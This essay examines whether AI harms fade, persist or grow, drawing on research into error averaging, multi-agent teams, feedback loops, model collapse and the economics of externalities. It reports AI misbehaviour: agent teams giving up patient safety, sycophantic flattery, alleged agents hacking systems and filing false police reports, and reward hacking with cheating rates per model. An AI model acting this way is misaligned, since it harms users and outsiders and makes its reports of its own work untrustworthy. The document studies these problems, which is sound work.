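The most encouraging evidence for averaging comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It examines whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. In most of their tests, the researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. These correspond to the systematic and random parts of the formula above. The researchers called the share of error due to variance the model's "error-incoherence".

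That share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. As models got larger, they became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

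If errors vary from one attempt to the next, a user can reduce them by asking again and combining the answers. The researchers tried this with o4-mini, an OpenAI model, on difficult science questions, combining up to 32 answers to each one. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as expected for independent errors, and the bias didn't change. If a squared error of 10 consists of 4 from bias and 6 from variance, combining six answers cuts the total to 5, but adding more answers can't bring it below 4.

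Random errors cancel out only if somebody combines the answers. If ten people each ask once and one gets a bad answer, that person can't know that the other nine got good ones. For harmful advice, randomness affects who gets hurt more than how many do. It can also make the fault harder to find, because a tester who asks only once may get a good answer.

Combining attempts is even less useful once a model can act. A programmer can ask an AI agent for five versions of a database command and compare them, but if the agent has already deleted the database, another attempt won't bring it back. Hägele and colleagues similarly call this kind of averaging impractical for sequences of actions in the world, because people usually can't reset it and try again.

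Inconsistency also doesn't guarantee that the errors will cancel. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 60 of 100 attempts and the right one in the other 40, it is very inconsistent, but a majority vote among its answers will usually be wrong, because the jury theorem works in reverse when each answer is more likely to be wrong than right. This may also explain how the study fits with the evidence of shared errors, since a model can alternate between the right answer and a wrong one that other models also tend to give.

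A better model can make fewer errors of both kinds and still have a higher proportion of random ones, so a larger share of random error doesn't mean there is more of it. The remaining systematic errors can still do harm. The tests also used tasks with a clear right answer and, in the researchers' view, no serious mistake in what the models had been trained to aim for. The researchers worry that if developers do train a model towards the wrong objective, systematic error would come to dominate as the model improves. For example, a chatbot trained to please its users might flatter all of them, and averaging its answers would not remove the flattery.

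### Having AI agents check one another

Developers increasingly have several AI agents work together, but the agents may fail to catch each other's mistakes when they share them. Kim and colleagues studied a simple version of this, in which one model marked other models' answers. The marker generally scored models less accurate than itself too high, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was strongest for models from the same company.

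More elaborate teams have other problems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Sometimes a single agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

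The teams usually chose less safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. For two other models, the gap was around 35 points, and for the two weakest it was 5 points or less. When the researchers asked for a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another.

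The researchers then made each programmer agent submit its work for review by a separate reviewer, another programmer, or the manager. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did group chats. In the records from the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to attempt a fix when they found that it would harm patients. These differences statistically accounted for most of the gap, though they explained it less well on the news task.

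A team of nine agents isn't like a jury of nine, because jurors each judge the whole case, while these agents each had one part of the program and mostly stuck to it. The team did best when one agent was appointed safety lead, with authority to change any file, and the manager wrote a safety document for everyone. This restored a single point of responsibility, which is nearly the opposite of relying on the number of agents.

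The study has limits as evidence about averaging. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the results don't show how well a team of different models would check its work. The study also measured choices between safety and cost rather than factual mistakes. A single agent that spends more on treatment is safer by the study's measure, but a hospital with a fixed budget might have reasons to choose differently.

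Teams can also do badly when each agent serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which every user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. In each of its 77 scenarios, users shared something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. When agents running on Anthropic's Opus 5 shared a computing budget, they achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for a single agent.

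Adding agents often made matters worse. Among agents running on Sonnet 5, a smaller Anthropic model, the share that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. More communication didn't always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 69.5 percent of the time when they could message one another directly and 81 percent when they couldn't. This may be partly because agents without direct messaging could still use shared patient notes.

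These were failures of coordination, so they don't show how well independent judgements average out. But one result separates random failures from those caused by the software's design. When the researchers reran food orders and bookings in which Opus 5 agents had ignored a user's request, 45.5 percent came out right on the second try with no changes. Those original failures were the random kind that Hägele and colleagues describe. When the software stopped agents from completing an order until they had read all their messages, the figure rose to 73.1 percent.

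Other fixes worked even better. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the single agent's 84.3 percent, so groups of agents don't have to do worse. But the researchers had to work out what was going wrong in each setting, and a fix for one didn't always work in another. Restricting checkout to a lead agent, for instance, did little better than trying again. A developer who has made such a fix can fairly claim credit for it, but can't assume that other groups of agents will correct themselves.

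### Nudging many people at once

Opinions raise the same problem as errors. People have always influenced one another, but in many different directions. Askell and colleagues point out in Claude's constitution that Claude talks with many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same.

Errors that all go in the same direction can have a much larger total effect than errors that mostly cancel out. Imagine 10,000 newspaper columnists with 1,000 readers each, in an election between two candidates. Each columnist persuades five readers to switch sides, which changes the margin between the candidates by ten votes. If the columnists are equally likely to favour either candidate and choose independently, most of their influence cancels out, and together they typically move the margin by about 1,000 votes. Now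 suppose the same ten million people consult one chatbot, which persuades the same proportion of them to switch, but always towards the same candidate. The chatbot moves the margin by 100,000 votes.

Askell and colleagues therefore want Claude to help people reason for themselves and, by default, to avoid volunteering political opinions. They also ask it to treat its replies as policies, by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. They write that some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others. This is sensible, because the harmless uses don't help the victims. They also warn that Claude can repeat its mistakes across conversations, and that mistakes can compound, which is a separate problem.

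Even if Claude behaves as Anthropic intends, millions of users will get slightly one-sided answers if the people who design and train it have a slightly one-sided idea of fairness, because Claude applies its policy consistently. Competing chatbots would offset this only if they leaned the other way, which is hard to count on given the evidence that good models tend to share their mistakes.

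## Working out whether a harm fades, persists or grows

Harm that neither spreading nor averaging removes may still fade with time. Most people soon forget a chatbot's rude reply, but a wrong entry in a credit file can stay there for years and cause further trouble. A simple equation covers both cases:

next month's harm = (1 − d + g) × this month's harm + e

Here d is the decay rate, g is the further harm each unit of existing harm produces in a month, and e is the new harm that arrives from outside.

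Suppose credit software adds ten wrong marks a month to people's files, and each month people get a fifth of the existing ones removed. Then e is 10 and d is 0.2. The value of g is 0 if wrong marks never lead to others, 0.15 if every hundred existing marks lead to 15 more the next month through refused loans and missed rent payments, and 0.25 if they lead to 25 more.

| Marks in people's files | g = 0 | g = 0.15 | g = 0.25 |
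|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 24 | 29 | 32 |
| After 1 year | 47 | 92 | 159 |
| After 5 years | 50 | 191 | About 3,500 |
| Eventual level | 50 | 200 | No limit |

When d is larger than g, the number of marks rises until it levels off at e/(d − g). With e at 10 and d at 0.2, that level is 50 if existing marks don't lead to new ones (g = 0), and 200 if g is 0.15. When g is larger than d, the number never levels off. With g at 0.25, it grows by 5 percent a month, plus the marks the software adds.

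A harm can level off without going away. In the mildest case, there are still 50 wrong marks at any time, and they vanish only if the inflow stops. If the lender scraps the software, half the marks disappear in about 3 months when g is 0, and in about 13.5 months when g is 0.15. When g is 0.25, the marks double about every 14 months even though the software is gone.

The early figures are little help in working out which case applies, because after three months the three columns differ by only eight marks, and random variation could easily hide a difference that small.

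The equation treats d and g as fixed, but they rarely are. d may rise once victims start to complain, and no harm can grow by 5 percent a month forever, because the number of people it can affect is limited. But that limit is not reassuring if it is everyone who has a credit file.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Doctors who get used to the marks may look less carefully when the software is off.

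*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. If AI caused the drop, about six in every hundred patients went home with adenomas that the same doctors would previously have found. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, though chance could explain the difference from the original 28.4 percent.

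However, this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried or the patients different. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as it would if those centres had happened to have an unusually good three months. Five of the doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect how many adenomas they find.

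Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. The second group also had more men, which should have raised the rate. The result is therefore a reason for concern, but there is little other evidence like it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost clinical skill.

Whether lost skill returns is a question about d. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

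| Share of patients with such a growth | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they kept none of the improvement. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work.

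That would mean a high decay rate once the inflow stops, but the Norwegian trial can't confirm it. Nobody tested the doctors without AI during the middle period, so they may never have lost any skill to regain. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, which suggests that they hardly relied on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a lasting fall of about five percentage points among these doctors, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived, but doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could mask a loss.

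A hospital that keeps using the software keeps adding to the harm, so its doctors' ability to recover their skill without it matters mainly when the system fails. The harm to patients also fades at a different rate from the harm to doctors. A doctor might recover her skill within months, while a patient whose adenoma she missed may not have another colonoscopy for years.

Trainees are a harder case, because someone who has always worked with AI has no earlier skill to recover. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools randomised trials, found no trial that tested trainees in a later period without AI. Pedersen's less experienced group had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so their results don't show what happens to trainees who have always worked with AI.

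### Police records that confirm themselves

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers record crimes they see, so more patrols in a neighbourhood can lead to more records there, which lead to more patrols.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American supplier of crime-prediction software, on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two mainly poor and non-white areas than elsewhere, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra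 crimes to the records each day. The crime forecast for those places rose further and further above the forecast for the rest of the city.

The Markup (2021) notes that the study didn't use actual PredPol predictions, and that independent reviews are few because the companies haven't released their raw data. Others objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result doesn't need accurate estimates of drug use, because even representative records would become unrepresentative once targeted patrols started adding to them. This is a good reply about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect depends on the assumed 20 percent.

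Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics with a model in which one officer covers two neighbourhoods:

1. An urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in neighbourhood A and a black ball for each one in neighbourhood B.
2. Each morning, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood.
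3. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates. The officer should divide her time equally, but the urn does not tend to settle at half red. If it starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of red is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100 percent, because the early draws have a lasting effect. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because of past bias, the share of red will on average stay at 60 percent, so the bias persists, as a harm does when d equals g and nothing new arrives.

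Now suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. With equal numbers of balls in the urn, about 47.6 percent of new balls will be red, which is the correct share. But adding them pushes the urn below 50 percent red, so the officer visits A less often and finds fewer crimes there. When the urn is 40 percent red, only 37.7 percent of new balls are red. The share of red is always lower among new balls than in the urn, so the urn's share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the officer goes only to B.

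Starting from 100 balls of each colour, this drift would take trillions of recorded crimes to reduce A's share to a tenth. If B had twice A's crime rate, it would take about 8,800. So the practical problem for neighbourhoods with similar crime rates is that old bias persists, while for those with very different rates it is that the records increasingly concentrate on the neighbourhood with more crime.

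In this model, deleting old records speeds up the runaway instead of letting the bias decay. As an urn fills up, each new ball changes the proportions less. Removing balls regularly keeps the total small, so new balls keep their influence. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, Ensign and colleagues removed about 1 percent of the balls each day in a simulation of two Oakland areas. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the busier area, although it should have received only 56.7 percent of them.

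Residents' crime reports partly correct the problem, because people can phone the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the two Oakland areas' records give equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, the formula from Ensign and colleagues implies that the busier area ends up with about 60 percent of patrols. That is still too many, but the excess is small and stops growing. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which the researchers doubt. When they simulated PredPol's algorithm, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

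Their full correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in A and 10 percent in B, the police drop 90 percent of the crimes found in A from the software's data and 10 percent of those found in B. For each day, the chance of adding a record is then:

- A: 0.9 × A's crime rate × 0.1
- B: 0.1 × B's crime rate × 0.9

Both chances equal 0.09 times the crime rate, so the records grow in proportion to crime, not patrols. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares. The repair needs no access to the software's inner workings, but somebody has to decide to make it. It may fail if officers are more likely to record a given crime in one neighbourhood than in another.

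Real crime patterns are less stable than those in the urn model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime data from Baltimore and found that bias usually grew over time, unless a change in crime patterns shifted police attention to other neighbourhoods. The bias could also fall for a while and then rise again. A city that checked while bias was low might wrongly conclude that the problem had solved itself.

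### What happens when AI learns from AI?

Developers train language models on text from the web, which now includes a lot of text that earlier models generated. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that training on such text could ruin later models. *Model collapse* is the gradual decline of models trained on their predecessors' output. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews the debate, distinguishes early collapse, when models lose rare material, from late collapse, when their output has little variety left.

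Rare material disappears first because a sample can easily miss it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 sentences in the original data mentions a certain rare disease, and a model has learned this proportion perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences will learn nothing about the disease, and neither will any later model trained only on its predecessor's output.

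This assumes that each model's output replaces the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if developers keep the original data and add the new output to it. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, errors rose with every round and the text gradually became nonsense. But when each learned from the original stories plus everything the earlier models had written, errors stayed level or fell. The results were similar for models that generate molecular structures.

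The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to noisy data. The first model fits a line to real data and gets it slightly wrong, with an expected squared error of c. It then generates new data by adding fresh noise to points on its line, and the next model fits a line to that data.

If only the newest data count, each round adds another c to the error, so after n rounds the error is n × c. If the data accumulate, the output that enters in round i is only 1/i of the total. Its noise moves the line by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² as much squared error:

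c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. If developers instead discard the real data and generate a larger synthetic dataset each round, the terms shrink only as 1/i and their sum grows slowly without limit, so more data alone isn't enough to cap it.

| Data used in each round | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
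| Latest model's output, same amount each time | 10c | 100c |
| Latest model's output, more each time | About 2.9c | About 5.2c |
| Original data plus all later output | About 1.55c | About 1.63c |

Accumulating data keeps the error small by reducing how much new error each model adds. The error already in the data doesn't decay, and the hundredth model is still worse than the first. So this result supports the claim that the harm stays bounded, but not the claim that it corrects itself.

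In one exception, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on pictures of celebrities' faces, and errors kept rising slowly even as the data accumulated. Later models still produced faces that varied in major ways, but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. An average error score can hide this kind of loss, which matters most to people who depend on the rare material.

Later theory has mostly clarified when collapse happens. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in its mathematical model if synthetic data fully replace real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely anyway. *Context Collapse* also describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. This is a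 milder failure than a model becoming useless, but researchers call both "collapse".

*Position* (2025) argues that accumulation is the much more realistic condition, because nobody deletes the world's real data after training a model. People also keep producing new data, and synthetic data are getting better. But the share of real data is falling, and the paper leaves open whether it will fall to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that adding new real data in every round prevents collapse, so the supply of new human writing may matter as much as the existing stock.

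The best evidence from training at scale is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). It found that one round of training on synthetic data doesn't necessarily make a language model worse, and that mixing synthetic and natural data well can make it better. Synthetic text in the style of textbooks did produce some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts, and the results don't establish the effect of repeated rounds. Still, a general collapse looks unlikely while developers keep real data and choose their mixtures carefully. The gradual loss of rare material seems a more serious worry, and one model could still pass on a particular trait, such as a bias, to others.

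### Harms that build up over many conversations

A person who has fallen out with a friend asks a chatbot whether this proves that people can't be trusted. The reply is sympathetic and reasonable. She asks again every week, and the chatbot keeps agreeing with her version of events. After three months she has stopped considering any other explanation, even though a reviewer might approve every reply.

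This example comes from a position paper by Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, which reports no new experiment. They argue that safety testing suffers from "trajectory neglect", meaning that it underestimates harms that depend on a history of use because it concentrates on single outputs, identifiable incidents and vivid catastrophes. They present the example as a possibility to test and say that repeated use isn't necessarily harmful.

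Each flattering reply adds to e, while time and friends who disagree with her contribute to d. The harm breeds if her growing distrust leads her to consult the chatbot more and see less of the friends who might have corrected her. Li and colleagues also point out that a chatbot with a memory can carry a mistaken assumption about a user from one session to the next. Such a mistake may hardly decay unless she notices and corrects it.

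The evidence so far is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which repeated conversations with a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. They also cite a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation and found that the assignment had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People in the trial who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but this may be because lonely or unhappy people use chatbots more. Other research found that AI companions reduced loneliness for a while after each use. A few weeks is also a short time to detect a harm that builds slowly, as the table of wrong marks shows.

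Li and colleagues want researchers to measure people before they start using an AI system, repeat the measurements, vary one feature such as memory at a time, and follow people after they stop. The follow-up is essential for estimating how quickly a harm fades. They also warn that averages can hide the people worst affected, citing research in which social media use went with better moods in some teenagers and worse moods in others. Such studies are expensive and could delay useful products, so Li and colleagues propose asking for more evidence from a chatbot that offers companionship than from a tool for one limited task. That seems a fair compromise, though many people use general assistants for both companionship and limited tasks.

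### Estimating the rates

The most direct way to estimate decay is to stop the inflow and measure how much of the harm remains. Suppose a hospital's unaided detection rate fell from 28 to 22 percent after it introduced AI, then recovered to 25 percent three months after it removed the software. Half the loss disappeared in three months, so the remaining loss shrank by about 21 percent a month.

That figure is d − g, because the harm can produce more harm while it decays. It is enough to predict whether the harm will fade, but a regulator choosing a remedy may need to know the two rates separately. If wrong credit marks quickly lead to more wrong marks, stopping lenders from acting on disputed marks may help more than removing marks faster. To measure g, someone has to break the feedback loop in part of the system. For example, a police force could send some patrols to randomly chosen streets.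 If officers find as much crime per hour there as in the places the software targets, the extra records from the targeted places reflect extra patrols.

Where nobody can stop the inflow, past figures may help. Suppose 100 wrong marks in one month became 105 the next, and at another time 120 became 124. An extra 20 marks led to an extra 19 a month later, so 1 − d + g is 0.95 and d exceeds g by 0.05. Since 95 of the 105 marks came from the original 100, the other 10 are new, so e is 10. The eventual level is 10/0.05, or 200. Two pairs of figures are far too few for a real estimate. Random counting errors also make next month's total seem to depend less on this month's, so the harm appears to fade faster than it does.

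The level at which the harm settles is also very sensitive to g when g is close to d. With d at 0.2 and e at 10, the harm settles at 125 if g is 0.12 but at 500 if g is 0.18. Few studies of social harms could reliably tell those two values of g apart.

Combining groups in which harm changes at different rates can be even more misleading. Suppose there are 1,000 units of harm and no inflow. Nine-tenths of the harm shrinks by 15 percent a month, but the other tenth falls on a group in which it grows by 5 percent a month. The total drops to about 285 over 16 months, and anyone watching it would think the problem was nearly over. The total then rises to almost 1,900 after five years. Separate figures for the group would have shown the growth from the start.

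Before release, developers have to rely on simulation. *FairSense* (2025) describes a method that simulates the feedback between a system and its surroundings over a long period and tests which settings most affect long-term fairness. Predictive policing is one of its cases. A simulation can show that feedback could make a harm keep growing, and which assumption matters most, but someone still has to measure after release how much extra crime officers find when they patrol more.

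### When neither rate is known

There are often no usable figures for a new AI harm, but it still helps to ask whether the harm can produce more of itself. If a chatbot gives someone a bad recipe, the ruined dinner doesn't cause other ruined dinners, so g is zero and only the decay rate and the inflow matter. g could be large if the system's output returns as its input, or if the harm makes its victims more exposed to further harm.

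The next step is to look for a source of correction outside the loop. In the cases above, residents' phone calls limited the drift in police records, and the original data limited the errors of later models. A lonely user's friends could do the same for her. If that source is shrinking, as real data are relative to synthetic data, past stability is weaker evidence about the future.

After that, the answer may still be a wide range. Suppose d could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3 and g anything from 0 to 0.2, with ten new units of harm a month. In the best case, the harm settles at about 33 units. In the worst, it grows by 10 percent a month even without new arrivals. Anyone who says the harm will fade is assuming that d exceeds g, and needs a reason to think so. A few quiet months aren't a good reason, because a growing harm can look much like a fading one early on.

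Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that this kind of uncertainty can favour acting early. They compare it to a pandemic, in which border closures work best before anyone has complete information and may be useless once the information is complete. If a harm grows by 10 percent a month, a regulator who waits a year for better data faces about three times as much of it. But the comparison assumes that the harm spreads, and early restrictions have drawbacks if it turns out to fade. A small trial that includes a period with the system switched off would often be a cheap way to find out whether the harm spreads or fades, provided people can recover from it.

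## Checking whether anyone has a reason to fix the harm

If a harm won't fade by itself, someone has to spend money or effort to fix it. A developer that is losing customers over a fault will usually do so. But when the harm is an externality, the developer may know exactly what is wrong and still save money by leaving it alone.

### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

The classic remedy, which the English economist Arthur Pigou set out in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), is a tax equal to the cost that falls on outsiders. Suppose each tonne of soot from a factory does $50 of damage to the neighbours' health and washing. The owner pays for coal and wages but not for the damage, so he has no reason to buy filters. With a tax of $50 a tonne, he will remove whatever soot he can for less than $50 a tonne and pay the tax on the rest. To set the tax, the government needs to know how much damage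 a tonne of soot does, but it doesn't need to know anything about filters.

In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Ronald Coase pointed out that the people involved can sometimes settle the matter without a tax. He discussed an English court case between a confectioner with noisy machinery and the doctor next door. Suppose, using invented figures, that quiet is worth $300 a month to the doctor and quieter machines would cost the confectioner $200 a month. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner changes his machines. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor can pay him $250 a month to change them, which leaves both better off. The noise stops in both cases, and the law determines only who pays to stop it.

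This works only if the rights are clear and bargaining is cheap. Coase knew that bargaining is often expensive, and he suggested that government regulation might work better for problems such as smoke, which affect many people at once.

### Fifty million people who lose $2 each

Suppose a fault in an AI billing assistant costs 50 million people $2 each, and the company could fix it for $10 million. The total loss is $100 million, ten times the price of the fix. But bringing a claim costs $500, so even someone who wins back their $2 loses $498 by suing. Nobody sues, so the company saves $10 million by leaving the fault in place.

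The customers could pay for the fix themselves, at 20 cents each, and be $1.80 better off. But somebody would have to find them, explain the fault and collect the money, and if that costs more than $1.80 a person, it wipes out the gain. Even if it costs less, each customer does best by letting the others pay, because the fix will help her whether or not she contributes. Many customers will never learn that they lost $2. Ignorance is an even bigger obstacle with other AI harms. A man whom credit software wrongly turns down sees only the refusal, so he can't tell whether he would have got the loan with better software.

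The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups overcome these problems more easily than large ones. If the same $100 million loss fell equally on five banks, each would lose $20 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole fix. The company is in an even stronger position than the banks because it keeps the entire $10 million it saves. It can afford to hire a lobbyist to oppose a rule that would make it pay, while no single customer has a reason to hire one to support the rule. Olson noted that large groups do organise when an association offers its members something else they want, as trade unions and professional bodies do. Once an association exists, it can take up a small grievance at little extra cost.

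Leaving aside legal fees and reputation, the company will fix the fault once it expects to lose more than $10 million by leaving it.

| Who acts | What the company expects to pay if it does nothing | Does it fix the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, one at a time | Nothing | No |
| A class action with a 5 percent chance of winning $100 million | $5 million | No |
| A class action with a 30 percent chance of winning $100 million | $30 million | Yes |
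| A government that taxes the company $2 per customer harmed | $100 million | Yes |
| A regulator with a 20 percent chance of finding the fault and imposing an $80 million fine | $16 million | Yes |

A class action is a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. If it costs $5 million to bring, that is 10 cents a customer instead of $500. Any chance above 10 percent that the customers will win is enough to make the company act.

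The tax leaves even more room for error. Any tax above 20 cents per customer would work, so the government could underestimate the harm almost tenfold and still get the fault fixed. But somebody has to know about the fault to count the customers it harmed. A regulator with the power to demand records can look for faults that no customer would notice, but it can't look everywhere, and the company will lobby it too.

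Only some of these remedies count as self-correction. A class action counts if courts already hear such cases, but a tax that a legislature would first have to pass does not.

### Who loses when an AI system fails?

Harm from an AI system can fall on the user who pays for it, on a company that deploys it, or on an outsider who does neither. A programmer who pays for an AI assistant notices when its code won't run, and she can quickly switch to a rival. An airline whose chatbot promises refunds that passengers aren't due has to pay or dispute them, so it will complain to its supplier. In both cases, some of the developer's revenue comes from whoever loses money.

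A job applicant whom screening software wrongly rejects has no such leverage over the developer. The employer does, but it loses only to the extent that she would have done the job better than the person it hires instead, and it may never find out that she would have.

Customers can do little about a fault that nobody can see. In the painkiller example, users who got slightly wrong advice are free to leave, but few would ever connect a hospital stay with something a chatbot told them months earlier.

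AI agents can also harm people who have never dealt with the developer. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, alleges that agents hacked into another company's online platform, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The Australian government is also an outsider, but it is a single, powerful victim with a lot at stake, so it can do far more about its loss than 50 million people who have each lost $2. The advocacy groups are the kind of existing association Olson had in mind. They are asking for a court order rather than compensation, so nobody has to add up what each victim lost.

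### Information that lets buyers choose

An AI agent that cheats on its work mainly harms whoever is paying for the work. Developers call it *reward hacking* when an agent gets a good score without doing the task, for instance by finding a hidden answer key. Buyers have a strong reason to avoid such agents if they can identify them. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that uses 17 benchmarks to measure reward hacking and other hazards. The company notes that developers keep much of their own test data private.

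Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, at 0.8 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1 percent of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. At these rates, with 20 chances to cheat per working day, Astra would cheat about once every six working days and Gemini 3.8 Flash twelve or thirteen times a day. Test scenarios may be more tempting than ordinary work, though, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the rates.

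Few buyers would pay to test dozens of models themselves, since their rivals would also benefit once the results got out. Gray Swan avoids this problem by funding the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it keeps full control of its published findings and has a policy on conflicts of interest. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes one of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, as a member of OpenAI's board. An OpenAI model came first in the ranking, so a careful buyer would want a second opinion, though Kolter's role doesn't mean the ranking is wrong.

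CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, uses different tests from Gray Swan's and gets different figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 did best on CheatBench, with an 11 percent chance of cheating, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 39 percent. On Gray Swan's benchmark, four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5. Grok did badly on both. A buyer can therefore be fairly confident about avoiding the models that cheat most, but much less confident about picking the best one.

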